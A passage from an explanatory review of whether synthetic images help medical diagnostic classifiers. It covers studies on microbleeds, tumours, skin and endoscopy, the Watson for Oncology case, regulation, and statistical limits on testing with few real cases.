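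This was a favourable case for synthetic data because the lesion was simple, its physics was known and the backgrounds were real brains. Hsu and colleagues caution that they tried only one setting of a deliberately simple generator, and that 20 real scans alone gave 81% sensitivity, which left little room for improvement. The real-only detectors never trained on the 75 healthy scans used as backgrounds. Adding those scans to their training data without drawn lesions would have shown whether the drawn lesions or the extra brains changed the results.

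The false alarms may arise because a detector trained on many extra dark dots, all labelled as microbleeds, gets no extra practice at rejecting vessels and calcium. He, Zhang and colleagues therefore added synthetic look-alikes and labelled them as harmless. Their detector found 88.5% of the microbleeds in 370 Australian scans of a different MRI type from the training scans, more than any other detector they compared. But it also had a new loss function and extra training in locating the centre of each lesion, so its lead can't be credited to the synthetic lesions alone.

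Results also depended heavily on the detector. When Hsu and colleagues trained on synthetic lesions alone, their main detector still found 75% of the real lesions, but a second detector, which was the better of the two when trained on real data, found 27%.

### Patients from other hospitals

A classifier often does worse at a hospital whose scanners or patients differ from those in its training data. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues did the most to popularise synthetic data as a remedy, with *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024). They trained diffusion models on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs, generated images balanced by hospital or by patient group, and added them to the real ones.

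On X-rays from a hospital system that neither the generator nor the classifier had seen, the average AUROC over five conditions rose by 5.2% in relative terms, so an AUROC of 0.80 would become about 0.84. The AUROC gap between men and women shrank by 44.6%. In the skin experiment, which limited one sex to at most 100 training images, sensitivity to three types of skin cancer rose by 27.3% in relative terms on patients like those in the training set and by 63.5% on an Australian population.

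The study was better designed than most. For the X-rays and skin photographs, the team trained every classifier for the same number of steps and compared the synthetic images with several classical remedies, including showing the network under-represented patients more often. But the skin generator had also trained on unlabelled photographs from the outside populations used in the tests, which gave it information about how their images look. The tissue generator had trained on 1.8 million unlabelled images.

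On tissue slides from a new hospital, the best combination of synthetic images and classical colour changes beat a plain baseline by 48.5%. It beat a classifier trained with the colour changes alone by only 3.2%, so most of the gain was available without a generator.

These results are good evidence that synthetic images can help under-represented groups of patients, provided the group has a label that a developer can use to request images from the generator. Faint forms of a disease seldom have such a label. Ktena and colleagues also observe that a generator may be unable to produce some combinations of disease and patient group, or may produce them with little variation.

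### Brain tumours: three classifiers, three results

In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (Noriega Cedeño, 2026), the same synthetic images helped one classifier and had no effect on another. The four classes were three kinds of brain tumour and scans without a tumour. Noriega Cedeño trained twelve GANs, one for each combination of class and viewing angle, on 310 to 521 images each, and added one or two synthetic images per real image.

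| Classifier | Accuracy, real only | Accuracy with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest on fixed image features | 80.7% | 79.6–80.3% |
| Small network trained from scratch | 93.9% | 94.7–95.0% |
| Pretrained network (MobileViTV2) | 94.2% | 94.7–95.0% |

The random forest, a set of decision trees, did not benefit. The small network's gains were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The pretrained network's best result remained significant, with a gain of 1.02 points in a paired comparison, or about ten of the 1,000 test images. Noriega Cedeño gave that network the same number of training steps with and without synthetic images, so extra training does not explain the gain.

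By one measure, the best of the twelve GANs covered less than 9% of the variety in the real images. The gain despite such narrow coverage suggests that the synthetic images worked mainly as a regulariser. Regularisation may raise accuracy on typical tumours, but the gain is not evidence that the network learned to recognise unusual ones. The study did not test whether classical augmentation would have done as well.

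### Injuries that looked too clean

*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* makes that comparison. The researchers had 362 photographs for recognising severe bleeding and injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs. The photographs show injuries simulated with make-up on actors and manikins during disaster exercises, so the findings apply only indirectly to real wounds. The researchers expanded each class to 2,000 training images, either with seven generative methods or with AugMix, a classical method that blends several altered versions of one picture.

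No generative method beat AugMix on all five tasks with either of two types of classifier. With the second type, a method that reworked real photographs with a fine-tuned generator beat AugMix on four tasks, by 1 to 9 points, and was 0.9 points worse on the fifth. Images made from prompts alone by an OpenAI model did very well on bleeding with one type of classifier but were 15 points worse than AugMix with the other. The test sets were small, roughly 110 photographs per task, and the paper's error estimates cover only the randomness of the augmentation, so differences of a few points mean little.

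The team then looked at why the images added so little. They hand-picked about 50 of the most convincing images from each of several methods and gave them to classifiers trained on real photographs with AugMix. The classifiers' recall was between 11% and 45% higher on these than on matched real photographs. Most of the generated injuries were clean, well-lit textbook cases, without the dirt, shadow and awkward camera angles of the real pictures. Hand-picking probably exaggerated this, since people choosing convincing images tend to choose clear ones.

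A classifier learns most from cases near the boundary between two classes, so easy examples add little. Synthetic images can be easy examples, as with the lung nodules that were easier to detect in synthetic scans than in patients. If the same is true of a subtle disease, the synthetic images would mainly repeat what the classifier has already learned.

The team repeated the experiment on photographs of industrial welds, starting from 500 real images per class. AugMix reached 80.5% and the generative methods between 75.4% and 77.8%, which suggests that the small number of injury photographs was not the only reason the generative methods did worse.

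### Compared with more real images

Sagers, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Medical Image Classifiers with Synthetic Data from Latent Diffusion Models*, made an early attempt to measure how many synthetic images improve a classifier as much as one real image, which a hospital needs to know when deciding how to spend its budget. They generated 458,920 images of nine skin diseases with a pretrained model and trained classifiers on between 1 and 228 real images per disease.

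Accuracy was 29.4% with 32 real images per disease, classical augmentation and ten synthetic images per real one. It was 26.3% with 64 real images per disease and no synthetic ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 320 synthetic images therefore helped at least about as much as 32 more real ones. Guessing among the nine diseases would give 11%. The benefit shrank as the real data grew. With 228 real images per disease, the three generation methods changed accuracy by +2.0, −0.4 and −2.2 points, none of them significant. Raising the number of synthetic images from 10 to 75 per real one gave no reliable further gain.

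Sagers and colleagues concluded that the gains from adding synthetic images were much smaller than those from adding real ones. Newer comparisons support this conclusion, including the microbleed table and the experiment on multiple sclerosis scans by Shidani and colleagues. However, Sagers and colleagues used only the nine most common of 114 conditions, because the others had too few images for the experiment. They therefore did not test the truly rare diseases in that collection, for which a hospital would most want synthetic data.

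A generator can still be the faster source of images. In the injury study, about four hours of staging and photography yielded 8 to 16 usable pictures, while each generator that the team ran itself made at least 2,000 images per class in under 48 hours of computing. Even if it takes many generated images to match the benefit of one real picture, they might be worth using, provided they improve the classifier at all.

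### How a study's design can create or hide a gain

**Weak baselines.** Without augmentation, the classifiers in the injury study gave the most common answer for every photograph, so almost any added images would have looked like an improvement. A weak baseline also made the gain look larger for the tissue slides in the study by Ktena and colleagues, where it ranged from 3.2% to 48.5% depending on the baseline.

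**Extra training steps.** Developers usually train a classifier for a set number of epochs, or passes through the training set. Doubling the training set then doubles the number of steps, and the classifier may improve only because it trained for longer. This probably explains part of Kua and Song's largest gain. In their chest X-ray comparison, Dutt and colleagues trained every classifier for 20 epochs, so the augmented classifiers took twice as many steps, although the team reports that performance had levelled off by then.

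Counting epochs can also make synthetic data look more efficient than they are. Noriega Cedeño's small network reached its best point after 177 epochs on real images alone and after 63 to 102 epochs with synthetic images added. But the epochs with synthetic images contained two to three times as many images, so by a rough count the network had processed at least as many images by its best point.

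**Leakage through the generator.** If a generator trains on patients who are also in the test set, it may copy their images into the classifier's training data, and the classifier can then score well by memorizing them. Dividing the patients before training any model, including the generator, avoids this. He, Zhang and colleagues did so in every round of their cross-validation, and used only the training patients for the measurements that set the size and position of their drawn lesions. Noriega Cedeño found that 104 images in the public training set were exact copies of test images, removed them, and discarded any synthetic image that closely matched a real one. But the dataset had no patient identifiers, so different slices of one person's brain could still be in both the training and test sets. Leakage is harder to rule out with pretrained generators. Sagers and colleagues could not confirm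 that their test photographs were absent from the internet images used to train Stable Diffusion.

Picking the best of many generators can make a useless one look helpful. Suppose a developer tries eleven useless generators, and the AUROC for a rare label typically varies by 0.03 from run to run by chance. The best of the eleven will appear to raise the AUROC by about 0.05 on average. Only a fresh test set, or choosing the generator on separate validation images, would expose this. The highest "Pleural Other" score in the X-ray comparison was 0.04 above the baseline, a gain of similar size.

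Of the studies in this section, only the microbleed study by Hsu and colleagues reported sensitivity by lesion size, and sensitivity did not improve for the smallest lesions. The others reported results by disease, by patient group or overall, which can hide a loss of sensitivity to faint forms of a disease.

**Artificial class balance.** Adding synthetic images to the diseased class changes how common the disease appears to be, and the classifier's probabilities change with it. If the synthetic images are faithful, the correction is

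true odds = predicted odds × (odds of disease in the clinic ÷ odds of disease in the training set)

The eye clinic trains its software on 5,000 healthy and 5,000 diseased retinas, so the odds of disease in the training data are 1. Among its patients, the odds are 50 to 5,000, or 0.01. A patient scored at 50% therefore has a true risk of about 1%, and a patient scored at 90% has a risk of about 8%. AUROC doesn't measure this error. If a study keeps the same cutoff before and after adding synthetic images, it will report a jump in sensitivity, as probably happened with the 50 rare X-rays. The matching rise in false alarms may go unnoticed if the study doesn't report specificity.

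Other choices can hide a real benefit. Overall accuracy and small test sets can hide an improvement on a rare class as well as a loss. A developer who tries only one ratio of synthetic to real images may pick one that is too high, and a classifier already near its limit has little room to improve. He, Xiang and colleagues mixed real and synthetic X-rays but reported no confidence intervals, so their trial can't rule out a benefit either.

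### When adding helps

The gains are most reliable when there are only tens of real images per class, and in the skin study they had mostly faded by about 200. They are also larger when the generator adds information the classifier lacks, such as other patients' scans, unlabelled images from the target hospital or a physical model of the lesion. A generator trained only on the classifier's own images can still act as a regulariser, but a well-tuned classical method often regularises just as well.

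The generated images must also contain the sign, which is easiest to ensure when the developer decides where the lesion goes and can check afterwards that it is there. For subtle signs, the set probably also needs findings that look similar but are not the sign, or the classifier will become more sensitive but raise more false alarms. The same images can help one network and not another, so a gain measured on one classifier is only weak evidence that another will improve.

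The best ratio of synthetic to real images varied between studies but was usually low. It was four to one for the rare X-ray finding, one to one for the brain tumours, and between one and five to one for the three methods that the injury study tested at several ratios. Sagers and colleagues saw no reliable gain beyond ten to one. The eye clinic's plan, with 99 synthetic retinas for every real diseased one, is far outside that range. The clinic would do better to generate perhaps 50 to 500, choose the number by testing on real photographs, and handle the remaining imbalance by weighting errors on diseased eyes more heavily in the loss.

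The clinic could also train on the synthetic retinas first and finish on the real ones. Moroianu and colleagues compared this two-stage scheme with plain mixing for chest X-rays. In principle it limits dilution, because the last adjustments to the network come only from real patients. The clinic would still have only 50 real examples of the disease.

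## Reviews of the literature and reports from clinical use

Each experiment described so far tested a few generators on a few tasks. To find out what usually happens, Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez reviewed 160 peer-reviewed studies from January 2020 to September 2025 that trained a diagnostic model on synthetic images and measured its performance. They published the review in *JMIR AI* in October 2026.

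### Typical gains and losses

Adding synthetic images to real ones usually helped. The table shows the median change in several measures and what each change would mean for a model that started at 0.80.

| Measure | Median change | A score of 0.80 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | +7.8% | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | +5.3% | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | +4.3% | 0.83 |
| AUROC | +4.0% | 0.83 |
| Specificity | +1.5% | 0.81 |
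| Dice score | +1.2% | 0.81 |

The percentages are relative, so a 5.3% gain in sensitivity is about four percentage points here. The Dice score measures how well a network's outline of an organ or lesion matches a reference outline:

Dice = 2 × shared area ÷ (network's area + reference area)

When synthetic images replaced real ones, the median Dice score (1 is a perfect match) fell by 10.2%, which would take a model from 0.80 to about 0.72. AUROC also tended to fall. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez conclude that synthetic images are more useful as a complement to real data than as a substitute, which is consistent with most of the replacement experiments.

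The specificity figure is mildly reassuring, because specificity would have fallen if the typical gain in sensitivity came merely from flagging more people. However, researchers reported sensitivity 88 times and specificity only 50 times, so many of the sensitivity gains have no matching figure for false alarms.

All these changes were measured against the original real data. The review treated classically augmented training sets as a separate category and gives no median for the gain over them, so it is unclear how much of the benefit a developer could have got by flipping and rotating images. GANs were used in 74% of the studies and diffusion models in 18%. If GANs miss more of the variety in the data than newer generators do, the newer ones may do better than these medians suggest.

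### How reliable the studies are

Two reviewers judged each study on seven points, such as patient selection and whether the generator's training data was kept separate from the test data. After discussion, they rated 60 studies (38%) at low risk of bias, 67 at some risk and 33 at high risk. Statistical reporting was the weakest point, with only 26 studies doing well. The ratings are approximate, because the reviewers had agreed on only 55% of them before discussion and used their own criteria, as there was no established tool.

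A low rating doesn't mean that a study looked for lost features, since none of the seven points concerns subtypes or lesion size. Most teams didn't release their code or synthetic images, so outsiders can't count the lesions.

More than 80% of the studies lacked either a sample size or a measure of uncertainty, so the review couldn't give more weight to larger and more precise studies. A result from 100 test images counted as much as one from 10,000. Some studies also contributed several results.

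### Why a median can't show what happened to a rare subtype

Suppose 5% of the patients with a disease have a rare form. A classifier trained on real images finds 82% of the common cases and 42% of the rare ones, for an overall sensitivity of 80%. After its developers add synthetic images, it finds 88.7% of the common cases and none of the rare ones. Overall sensitivity rises to about 84.3%, a relative gain of 5.3%, which matches the median in the review. A classifier whose sensitivity rose by 5.3% on both forms would show the same overall gain.

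The Dice score can also stay high when a network misses a small lesion. If a scan contains one lesion of 1,000 voxels and another of 10, a network that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the small one scores 2 × 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 1,010), or about 0.995.

Taking a median across studies hides still more. If five studies report changes of −20%, +2%, +4%, +5% and +7%, the median is +4%, and it would still be +4% if the worst result were −1%. A reader who cares about rare disease needs to know about the −20%. Collecting the subtype results that some studies report would not help much, because the rare forms of pneumonia and of melanoma have little in common, and a generator might keep one and lose the other.

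### How selective publication would tilt the figures

Researchers are more likely to write up a method that worked, and journals are more likely to accept it. This can make the median published gain positive even if adding synthetic images has no effect on average. Suppose it has none, but chance and differences between tasks scatter the results so that about two-thirds of them fall within 6% of zero. The median published gain is then 4.0% if only the improvements are published, and 1.9% if half of the failures are published too.

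The first figure happens to equal the review's median gain in AUROC. This doesn't show that the gain is false, because the 6% scatter is invented and several careful experiments with adequate baselines found real improvements. The published losses from replacement also show that researchers report bad results, though a team can publish a poor replacement result beside a good augmentation result without weakening its paper. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez excluded preprints and conference papers to keep the quality of reporting high, which probably also excluded some unfavorable results.

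The selection rules in the review of rare diseases favored successful studies. Finetti and colleagues read 148 articles in full and kept 118. One of their five reasons for exclusion was failed augmentation, meaning that the article reported an unsuccessful or unreliable attempt. They don't say how many of the 30 excluded articles fell under that rule, so the number could be anywhere from almost none to two dozen. Either way, their finding that these techniques improved models comes from a set of studies that left out the clearest failures. Excluding failures is reasonable in a review meant to map the methods in use, but it makes the review unsuitable as evidence that the methods work.

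### Rare diseases, but not rare forms of them

The 118 studies cover more than eighty rare diseases, with blood cancers the largest group. Finetti and colleagues recorded each study's disease, data type, method and dataset size, but not which forms of the disease the data contained. A study of acute myeloid leukaemia, for instance, appears under that name whether or not its images included the rarer subtypes.

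Many studies also omitted the size of the dataset. Only 57% gave the number of examples either before or after augmentation, and fewer than a third gave both. Without both numbers, readers can't work out how much the added images diluted a subtle form of a disease, even if they know its share of the real images.

Finetti and colleagues observe that classical augmentation can't produce patient characteristics that nobody has observed. They are more hopeful about GANs, which they say can create new images that capture the variety of a disease. This is too optimistic for a generator trained only on the same few patients, because of the data processing inequality. They also report that few studies checked the generated samples themselves, and that most judged them by whether the downstream model improved. Independent assessment by clinicians and testing against outside data were limited.

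According to *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* (2026), such a check would need to examine a synthetic tumour's margins and its pattern of hormone receptors. These features help doctors identify the cancer and choose a treatment, but a synthetic tumour can lose them and still look realistic.

### Endoscopy

In endoscopy, doctors use a camera inside the gut to look for polyps and other lesions. *Synthetic data generation*, a 2026 article by Gatoula, Iakovidis and colleagues in *Nature Reviews Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, tabulates 20 studies that generated synthetic endoscopy images. Fifteen of them compare a model trained on real images alone with one trained on both real and synthetic images. Adding synthetic images improved performance in 14 of these studies and lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 63.9% in the other.

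The table lists these figures under "Best Results", so they show what each method achieved at its most favourable setting. The table has no column for external validation, which tests a model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training images. Only six of the 20 studies asked people to assess the generated images.

Eleven of the studies describe their subject only as polyps, with or without normal tissue. Some polyps stand up on a stalk and are hard to miss, while others are flat and pale, and a score for "polyps" combines both kinds. Several of the source datasets are also tiny, and six of the studies used one with 612 images from 23 patients. If 1% of patients with polyps have a certain rare form, there is a 79% chance that none of the 23 has it.

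One study in the table isolates a subtle form. In 2022, Yoon and colleagues generated images of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can turn into cancer and are easy to overlook. Adding them raised the AUROC for detection from 0.90 to 0.96. This is some of the best evidence that synthetic images can help with a subtle sign, and it deserves more weight than many gains on polyps in general. The approach depended on somebody having already identified the lesion type and collected examples of it. The team used private data, so others can't easily repeat the test.

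*And Artificial Intelligence Created the Polyps…*, a 2026 editorial about synthetic images for teaching endoscopists, calls for generators that cover rare and difficult lesions. It adds that using the images to train detection software would require far stricter validation than using them for teaching.

### Reports of harm to patients

Neither Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez nor Finetti and colleagues report a patient whose disease went undetected because a diagnostic system was trained on generated images. This is not evidence of safety, because neither review collected patient outcomes. The studies they cover mostly tested models on stored images, so the results did not affect any patient's care.

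The nearest well-documented precedent is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. Its training cases described invented patients, but IBM's executives told customers that its advice came from real ones. The program did not diagnose disease, and no generative model was involved.

### Watson for Oncology

The main account is STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). STAT, a medical news site, obtained parts of two slide presentations that Andrew Norden, then a deputy chief health officer at IBM Watson Health, gave in June and July 2017. At the time of the report, IBM said that 230 hospitals worldwide used the program, which covered 13 cancers.

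IBM had developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. According to the slides, doctors there and IBM engineers made up "synthetic" cases, or hypothetical patients, and one or two doctors for each type of cancer taught the program what to recommend. The number of cases, which ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, was "determined without statistical input", according to the slides.

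The slides described several recommendations as unsafe or incorrect. In one, the program advised chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage, and patients who are bleeding seriously should not receive it. The cancer centre said it believed this recommendation came up in testing and never reached a real patient. The documents STAT saw do not mention any harm to patients.

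The cancer centre also defended the invented cases. It said the developers had begun with historical records, but IBM found synthetic cases better suited to the task because old records reflect old standards of care and show only the treatments that patients at one hospital received. This is a fair argument, since a treatment approved last year can't appear in records from five years ago, but a doctor writing a case can include it. Some experts STAT consulted agreed that hypothetical cases could work if they represented real patients, and Jonathan Chen of Stanford wanted that checked.

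IBM's published checks were unlikely to expose a problem. They measured concordance, the share of cases in which the program and a group of oncologists chose the same treatment. According to one of Norden's presentations, these studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Concordance is also an average, so a program that gave dangerous advice to every patient with severe bleeding, and good advice to everyone else, would lose one percentage point of concordance if such patients made up 1% of the cases.

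Ross and Swetlitz describe reporting their STAT story in *Uncovering the safety flaws in IBM's Watson supercomputer*. They write that on the morning the story appeared, an IBM executive told colleagues of plans to add real patient data.

### What Watson can tell us about generated images

Watson is a weaker precedent than it first appears because doctors made up its cases, whereas a generator learns from real patients and tends to lose what is rare among them. A rare situation could be missing from Watson's cases only if no doctor thought of it or took the time to write it down. This could be an advantage, since a specialist can write ten cases of a complication she has seen twice, but the cases were few. If the 106 ovarian cases had been a random sample of patients, there would have been a 34% chance that none of them had a given complication found in 1% of patients.

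The faults described in the slides lay at least as much in the answers as in the cases. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which republishes a STAT investigation, found that a couple of dozen physicians at the cancer centre supplied the program's recommendations. Its advice therefore followed their preferences, and according to the slides it sometimes departed from national guidelines. In image classification, the equivalent fault would be a wrong label, such as "diseased" on a retina with no lesions.

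Watson was trained on invented cases in place of real records, so its training was closer to replacement than to generative augmentation. An eye clinic that keeps its 50 real images of diseased retinas in the training set has a safeguard that Watson's developers gave up.

The Watson case does show how such a weakness can stay hidden. Hospitals could not tell from the product what it had been trained on. As late as 2018, a senior IBM executive said publicly that Watson "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". Customers complained about bad recommendations, but outsiders connected the complaints to the training cases only after documents leaked.

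### What device makers disclose

By December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,430 medical devices that use AI or machine learning, and 76% were for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. It is unclear how many of them were trained on synthetic images. The FDA's public summaries of cleared devices often omit even the number of training examples, so they are unlikely to list where each example came from.

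*How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found more than 100 devices that use AI to generate data. This count is based on what the devices output, so it does not show how many were trained on synthetic data. These devices may have been trained entirely on patients' scans, and a classifier trained on thousands of generated X-rays would not be counted if it outputs only a probability.

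Searching documents for the word "synthetic" would not settle the matter either. *Synthetic Data in Healthcare and Drug Development* (2025) found that researchers use the word both for AI-generated data and, in clinical trials, for data observed in real patients. A third meaning covers Watson's hypothetical patients.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a legal requirement. Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Most diagnostic software that needs outside certification as a medical device counts as high-risk, though under the Act these duties apply to it from August 2027 at the earliest. A training set that lacks the faint form of a disease would seem not to be "sufficiently representative", but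 the Act doesn't specify how finely a developer must divide a disease into forms when checking this.

The same article allows a developer to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The rule protects patients' privacy, but it also means developers must consider synthetic data first when they check which people a system fails, even though synthetic data would be useless for this if the generator had dropped those people.

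The European Health Data Space (EHDS) became law in 2025, and most of its rules on reusing health data apply from 2029. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* reports that EU law has no definition of synthetic data and that there are no standard measures of its quality. It is also unsettled when synthetic data counts as anonymous under EU privacy law. This matters most for rare diseases, because patients with unusual cases are easier to recognise. Developers can hide these patients by adding statistical noise, but according to the review, this distorts groups that are already poorly represented. A hospital that shares synthetic images to comply with privacy law therefore has a reason to obscure the cases most needed to train a diagnostic model.

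In the United States and Britain, the relevant text is guidance that the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency jointly published in 2021. Its ten principles of good machine learning practice include using training and test data that represent the intended patients, and keeping test sets independent of training sets. The characteristics it lists as examples are age, sex, race and ethnicity. A dataset could represent all of these characteristics and still contain no cases of pneumothorax without a chest drain. The scorecard built by FDA researchers could fill part of this gap, but it sets no pass mark.

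*Synthetic Data in Healthcare* (Yalic, 2025), a white paper edited for BDVA, a European data industry association, argues that synthetic data can reduce data scarcity and bias in medicine. It lists uncertain legal governance and the lack of benchmarking standards among the obstacles to using such data.

### What missing reports can and cannot tell us

AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that developers had tested only three of 1,357 cleared devices for their effect on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Without such tests, evidence of harm from the other devices would have to come from doctors and patients who noticed something wrong.

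When software misses a disease, often nobody notices. The software shows no alert, and the patient goes home. If the disease is found a year later, it may look like a new case. If someone then finds a faint sign on the old scan, the doctor who read it may be blamed. A doctor who catches the software's mistake the same day has no harm to report.

Even a confirmed miss doesn't show that synthetic training data caused it, because software trained on real images also misses faint disease. According to *Generative adversarial networks for balancing and expanding data resources for computer-aided detection* (2026), current programs for colonoscopy persistently fail to detect flat adenomas, which are subtle growths that can become cancer. Suppose that among 100 patients with a subtle form of a disease, a classifier trained on real images would find 30, and one trained with synthetic images finds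 10. The second misses 90 patients, 70 of whom the first would also have missed. Nobody could look at the 90 scans and identify the 20 patients who were missed because of the synthetic images.

If one extra miss in 200 led to a report that blamed the training data, which is a generous assumption, 20 extra misses would still leave a 90% chance of no report. Two thousand extra misses would produce about ten reports, so having none would be strong evidence that nothing on that scale had happened. The lack of reports is therefore some reassurance against a large and widespread failure, but almost none about a rare form of one disease. Even the reassurance about a large failure depends on hospitals knowing that synthetic data were involved, and the device summaries give them little chance of knowing.

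A hospital could get a better answer by measuring sensitivity for each form of the disease on its archived scans from patients whose diagnosis was later confirmed. But only the developer can supply a baseline trained on real data alone for comparison, provided it kept one.

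## The argument for keeping real patient data primary

Much of the published advice is that synthetic data should complement real data, but it seldom spells out what that requires. Here, real patient data count as primary when a developer meets three conditions:

- The generator learns the disease from real patients' data, not from another generator's output.
- The classifier trains on every real image available for training, and synthetic images never take their place.
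- Only real patients' images decide whether the classifier works.

The three conditions do not require real data to outnumber synthetic data. The eye clinic could train on 50 real diseased retinas and 200 synthetic ones and still meet all three. A partner hospital that received only synthetic retinas would fail the condition on training, even if it tested its software on real patients.

*An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* similarly calls synthetic data a supplementary tool and says developers should base claims of clinical performance on real patients. Peng and colleagues also describe synthetic images as a complement to real ones, although their classifiers trained on synthetic images performed almost as well as those trained on real ones.

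### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Much of the value of a diagnosis lies in finding rare or subtle signs.
2. A generator can produce only what its training data and built-in knowledge contain.
3. A developer can find what a generator left out only by checking it against real cases that show the sign.
4. Therefore, developers cannot do without real cases.

By the data processing inequality, a generator's output cannot contain more information about a disease than its training data. But this limit is of little help in judging a particular generator. A training set of a million X-rays may well include more forms of a disease than a small hospital's archive.

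How much rare and subtle signs matter depends on what the software is for. They matter most in screening, which aims to find disease before it becomes obvious. Software that moves large bleeds to the top of an emergency department's reading list is useful mainly because it is fast, so it could miss some faint cases and still be worth having. But an ordinary diagnosis can include forms that are much harder to see than others. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that "lung cancer" covers both solid tumours and subsolid ones, which look hazy on a scan. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of this kind.

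The premise about finding omissions is too strong. The graders in London noticed that "mild" retinas showed no retinopathy because they knew what retinopathy looks like. A specialist's memory of past patients can therefore replace a set of real images when the sign is well known. Memory is much less help in judging whether a sign appears often enough, or in noticing that a form nobody has named is missing. It also can't be used to estimate how often the classifier will find the sign in patients. A safe, narrower premise is that nobody can measure a classifier's sensitivity to a sign without real patients who have it.

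This narrower version strongly supports testing on real patients, but it doesn't show that real images must stay in the training set. A partner hospital could accept every premise and still train on synthetic images alone, as long as it tested the result on its own patients. The case for keeping real images in training rests on the experiments, in which replacing them with synthetic ones usually lowered performance. Keeping images that a hospital already has also costs almost nothing, and they may contain signs of disease that the generator dropped.

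### What thirty real cases can prove

Suppose a classifier finds the disease in all 30 real patients who have a subtle form of it. That sounds conclusive, but if it misses a share p of such patients in general, the chance that it misses none of n is

(1 − p)^n

If a model's true miss rate is 9.5%, it has a 5% chance of missing none of 30 patients. A developer who sees no misses in 30 patients can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives this limit approximately, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

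The table gives the highest miss rate that each result leaves plausible, at the same level of confidence.

| Real cases tested | If the classifier misses none | If it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

An advocate of synthetic data can fairly reply that these numbers are small. Training a network may take thousands of images, but 60 test cases are enough to rule out a miss rate above 5%. On this view, a developer should train on synthetic images and save the few real cases for testing.

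Testing does take fewer cases than training, which is a good reason not to insist that most of the training images be real. But each form of the disease needs its own test cases, so ten forms with 30 cases each require 300 patients. If one person in 100 at a screening programme has the disease and one in ten of those has the subtle form, the programme must screen about 30,000 people to find 30 test cases of that form.

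Few classifiers find every subtle case, and when one misses some, estimating its sensitivity precisely takes more patients. The hip-fracture classifier that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested found 90% of 38 subtle fractures, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 96%. A hospital would need more than 300 subtle cases to estimate a sensitivity of about 70% to within five percentage points.

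A test set also becomes less reliable when developers reuse it to choose between classifiers. A classifier that misses 10% of subtle cases has a 4% chance of detecting all 30 in a test set. If a developer tries 20 such classifiers and their errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one will detect all 30. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same patients, so the true figure is lower, but a developer who keeps the best of 20 still can't apply the rule of three to its score.

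### Can synthetic cases do the testing?

*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to the premise about measuring sensitivity. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise COVID-19 on slices of chest CT scans and wanted to know how well these worked for each combination of age and sex. A small real test set of 187 patients had very few people in some groups. The team generated a synthetic test set of 71,037 slices and compared both sets with a real one the same size as the synthetic set.

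They measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares predicted labels with true ones and is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing. In groups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set, the estimate from synthetic data was off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.183 for the estimate from the small real set. In larger groups, the real set's estimate was more accurate, with an error of 0.070 compared with 0.178 for the synthetic estimate. At about 90 slices per patient, 1,500 slices come from only about 17 patients.

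The comparison gave the synthetic set an advantage, however, because the generator had trained on 644 of the 933 patients whose scans made up the two real test sets. The synthetic images drew on more than three times as many patients as the small real set, and many of those patients were also in the large set that served as the standard. A hospital with access to 644 more patients could test its classifier on them directly. The study is moderate evidence that a good generator can help rank labelled groups when there are very few real cases. It didn't test whether a synthetic set would reveal a classifier's weakness on a form of the disease that the generator had failed to reproduce.

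Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, approach the problem mathematically. They divide all possible cases into small regions, and in practice they centre each region on one of the few real labelled cases. In the limit of unlimited data, they prove that

true error ≥ error on synthetic cases − average gap between real and synthetic losses within regions

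This gives a minimum for the error, but a hospital needs to know the maximum. The paper's upper limit applies to an average error that weights each region by how often the generator produces cases there. A form of the disease that the generator never produces has no weight in that average, so a classifier could miss every patient who has it without changing the average.

Synthetic tests are more useful for exposing a weakness than for ruling one out. Peng and colleagues used an image-editing model to add a small calcified granuloma, usually a harmless scar, to real X-rays of normal chests. A classifier's AUROC for pneumonia fell from 0.965 to 0.957, and its average probability for the "normal" label on those X-rays fell from 0.754 to 0.721. These drops are small, but they give the developer something specific to check in real patients with such scars. If the scores had not changed, the developer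 would have learned only that scars generated by the image-editing model did not affect them.

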